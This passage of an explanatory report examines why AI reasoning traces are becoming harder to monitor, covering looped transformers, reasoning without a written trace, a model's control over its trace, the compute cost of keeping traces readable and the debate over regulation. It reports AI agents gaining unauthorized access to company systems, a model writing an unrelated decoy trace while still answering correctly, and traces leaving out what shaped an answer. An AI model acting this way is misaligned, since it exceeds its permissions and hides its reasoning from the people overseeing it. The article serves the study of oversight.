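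The increase is large even for this field. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes without a reasoning trace, and the horizon had doubled roughly once a year. At that rate, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take about 2.7 years. The two organizations used different problems, so the comparison is rough, but contamination would have to account for most of the increase for Astra to fit the trend.

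For an overseer, the time horizon is roughly how large a task a model can complete without leaving anything to read. Longer tasks should still show up in the trace. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, and concludes that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. That seems a little optimistic, because a long task may need writing only for its harmless parts, such as listing files, and not for the decision to misuse those files.

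### Repeating layers instead of writing steps

In early September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Its source, a person with knowledge of the model's development, said the technique improved performance but would make models reveal less of their thinking.

An ordinary transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build on the results of the one before. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it needs the trace as working memory. A model with recurrent depth sends its internal numbers through some of the same layers again before it writes, so it can take more steps in a single pass without more weights.

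Suppose a model has a list showing who manages whom in a large company, and has to name the person nine levels above a certain employee. It looks up one manager after another, and each lookup uses ten layers. With 60 layers, the model can do six lookups in one pass. It then has to write down the sixth name and continue from there, so anyone reading the trace sees that name. If the model runs its middle 40 layers twice, it has the equivalent of 100 layers and can do ten lookups in one pass, so it gives the answer without writing down the sixth name.

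These invented numbers also show why a developer might want the technique. Each token now takes 100 layers of computation instead of 60, so the looped model saves computing power if it needs fewer than 60% as many tokens. Writing also passes on little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the internal state it replaces can contain thousands of numbers.

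OpenAI has confirmed only part of this account. The system card's discussion of monitorability doesn't mention recurrent depth. Responding to what he called "confused reporting," Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also attributed the decline in monitorability to causes that don't depend on changes in architecture. His response limits how much looping Astra could use, but he didn't specify how much it does use.

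The limit is informative but fairly loose. If it also covers Sol, Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol, with Sol at half of GPT-4's depth and Astra at twice GPT-4's depth. AISI's September estimates of time horizon differ by a factor of more than eight, but time horizon needn't rise in proportion to depth, so these figures can't show how much of the increase comes from the architecture. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its traces, but that statement doesn't cover what Astra can do without a trace.

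### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and control over the trace

Two months later, OpenAI published a broader study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). The researchers measured two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without a trace, and controllability, or how well it can follow instructions about what its trace contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved performance without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

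They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives that token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

A likely reason for the link is that ordinary text often states a result without the working. To predict the number after "the total comes to", a model has to do the sum within a single pass, and pretraining rewards it for getting better at this. If so, the same progress that makes models useful also makes them harder to monitor, and a developer can't avoid this simply by leaving traces ungraded. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same pattern and adds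 that looped architectures can strengthen it. But newer models tend to differ from older ones in size, data and later training, so a correlation across generations can't isolate the effect of perplexity.

Controllability changed even more abruptly. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on instructions such as avoiding certain words in the trace or writing it entirely in lowercase. No current frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. OpenAI welcomed the result because a model that can't control its trace probably can't use it to mislead a monitor.

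Six months later, among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one example, Astra solved a physics problem correctly while alternating uppercase and lowercase letters throughout, as instructed. In another, it was told to think about anything except the question, so it wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. That question only asked for an official's name, which the model may have remembered. Long traces remain harder to control.

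OpenAI doesn't know why this happened. It is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, unlike in the accidents described earlier. It also found that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models.

This finding and an earlier one can both be right, though they seem to conflict. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the frontier models of the time. They measured how well a monitor performed, while the later study measured abilities that could make monitoring harder. A model can gain the ability to control its trace without using it. The models also differ, and a result for one generation may not hold for the next, as Astra's rising controllability suggests.

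In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki gives further reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so the boundary between graded and ungraded text is less clear than it was for the first reasoning models. The essay describes OpenAI's ability to rely on reading traces as "progressively diminishing".

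### Paying for longer traces

A developer can recover some monitorability by running a smaller model at higher reasoning effort instead of a larger model at low effort. Guan and colleagues found that the smaller model can match the larger one's performance and is easier to monitor because it writes down more of its reasoning. The monitorability tax is the extra total compute this takes.

These invented figures show how to work out whether the tax is worth paying:

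| | Larger model, low effort | Smaller model, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 80% | 80% |
| Tokens per task | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Price per 1,000 tokens | 10 cents | 4 cents |
| Cost per task | 10 cents | 16 cents |
| Bad runs that the monitor flags | 70% | 85% |

The smaller model costs 60% more per task, so the developer pays an extra $600 over 10,000 tasks. If 100 of those runs involve misbehavior, the monitor flags 85 of them instead of 70, so each additional detection costs $40. That expense is easy to justify if a missed run could delete a company's database, but not if it could only produce a badly formatted table.

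The developer can also switch models only for tasks that involve sensitive systems. If these make up 500 of the 10,000 tasks and account for half of the misbehavior, using the smaller model for them costs an extra $30 and detects 7.5 more bad runs on average, or $4 per additional detection. In both cases, the total cost is somewhat higher because the monitor has to process four times as much text, and users also have to wait longer.

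The exchange requires a smaller model that can match the larger one. As the best models do more reasoning without writing it down, a smaller model may need a very long trace to keep up, and on the hardest tasks it may not keep up at all. A developer can also have the large model reason at greater length. With Astra, that should help on many tests, since most of the gap with Sol narrowed when traces were longer. It would help less on the health questions, where even long traces left out the patient's opinion.

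Competition makes it harder for a developer to forgo a cheaper but less monitorable option, because the developer bears the whole disadvantage while other people share the benefit of fewer undetected failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a company that forgoes an algorithmic change that would make a model slightly more capable but its trace much less legible. The Forum treats legibility as one consideration among many, and points out that rewarding individual reasoning steps might improve safety even though it means training the trace.

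### Whether developers should have to keep reasoning readable

The current dispute goes back to the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Its authors came from competing companies, nonprofits and universities, and included Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Pachocki, who later disagreed about Astra.

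Greenblatt's first reaction to the report about recurrent depth was that it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt recognized that the looping seemed limited and that Astra still relied on written reasoning, but worried mainly about what might come next. A company with a working looped model can add loops until the model hardly needs to write at all. Some other critics were less alarmed after Pachocki's statement about depth, though several still wanted companies to agree not to go further.

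OpenAI replied in part that the critics had misidentified the cause. If the decline comes mostly from greater intelligence, banning loops would not stop it. Pachocki also warned that a false belief that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning could start "a race into unmonitorability". The two sides agree more than their tone suggested. Pachocki's essay calls for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. In the system card, OpenAI commits to accepting no further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. The card doesn't state the limit, so nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had crossed it.

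Europe already has one form of legal obligation. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the position paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and the EU's code of practice for AI models turns this into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Redwood Research and draganover would like companies to track or publish what their models can do without writing out their reasoning. Redwood's tests need little computing power, and this kind of disclosure would let outsiders see a trend like Astra's sooner, though it doesn't stop a company from releasing the model.

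In *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability must not reduce scrutability, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They begin with an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorized access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt, who took part in an outside investigation of the incident, said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' traces. Action logs can show which systems an agent entered, but they often can't show whether it knew it lacked permission.

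One objection is that a model forced to write readable reasoning may produce text that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Astra's trace about the sunlit desk was in clear English but had nothing to do with the answer, and it would satisfy a law that required a certain amount of legible text. The health questions are a more realistic warning, because the trace there was relevant and persuasive but left out what had influenced the answer.

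The objection is strong for short tasks and weaker for long ones. A model can write reasoning just for show only when it can solve the problem without the text. If a problem takes a person several days, Astra presumably still has to write down much of its reasoning, accurately enough to use it. Requiring readable reasoning would therefore still reveal something about long projects, which are probably where an agent can do the most damage. But the requirement would cover fewer tasks as models learned to do longer ones without writing out their reasoning.

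Lawmakers could regulate something other than the text. A limit on how much computation a model may do between tokens would address Greenblatt's main worry, and an auditor with access to the model could check it. However, it would not address gains from better pretraining. A limit on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning would cover both causes, but if OpenAI is right about pretraining, it would amount to a limit on capability. A minimum monitorability score comes closest to what overseers want. It would also give companies a reason to train models to score well on the test, and a model could meet the minimum despite rare failures.

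Training might make traces less decorative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a final training stage with a reward much like Anwar and colleagues' bonus for traces that predict the answer. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less useful, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. It isn't clear that this would fix the traces on the health questions, since a persuasive rationale can predict an answer perfectly without mentioning the patient's opinion.

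Any legal requirement would also have to specify who can read the traces. Outsiders normally get only OpenAI's summaries. AISI had planned to use these for monitoring, but in its September tests of Astra, up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.
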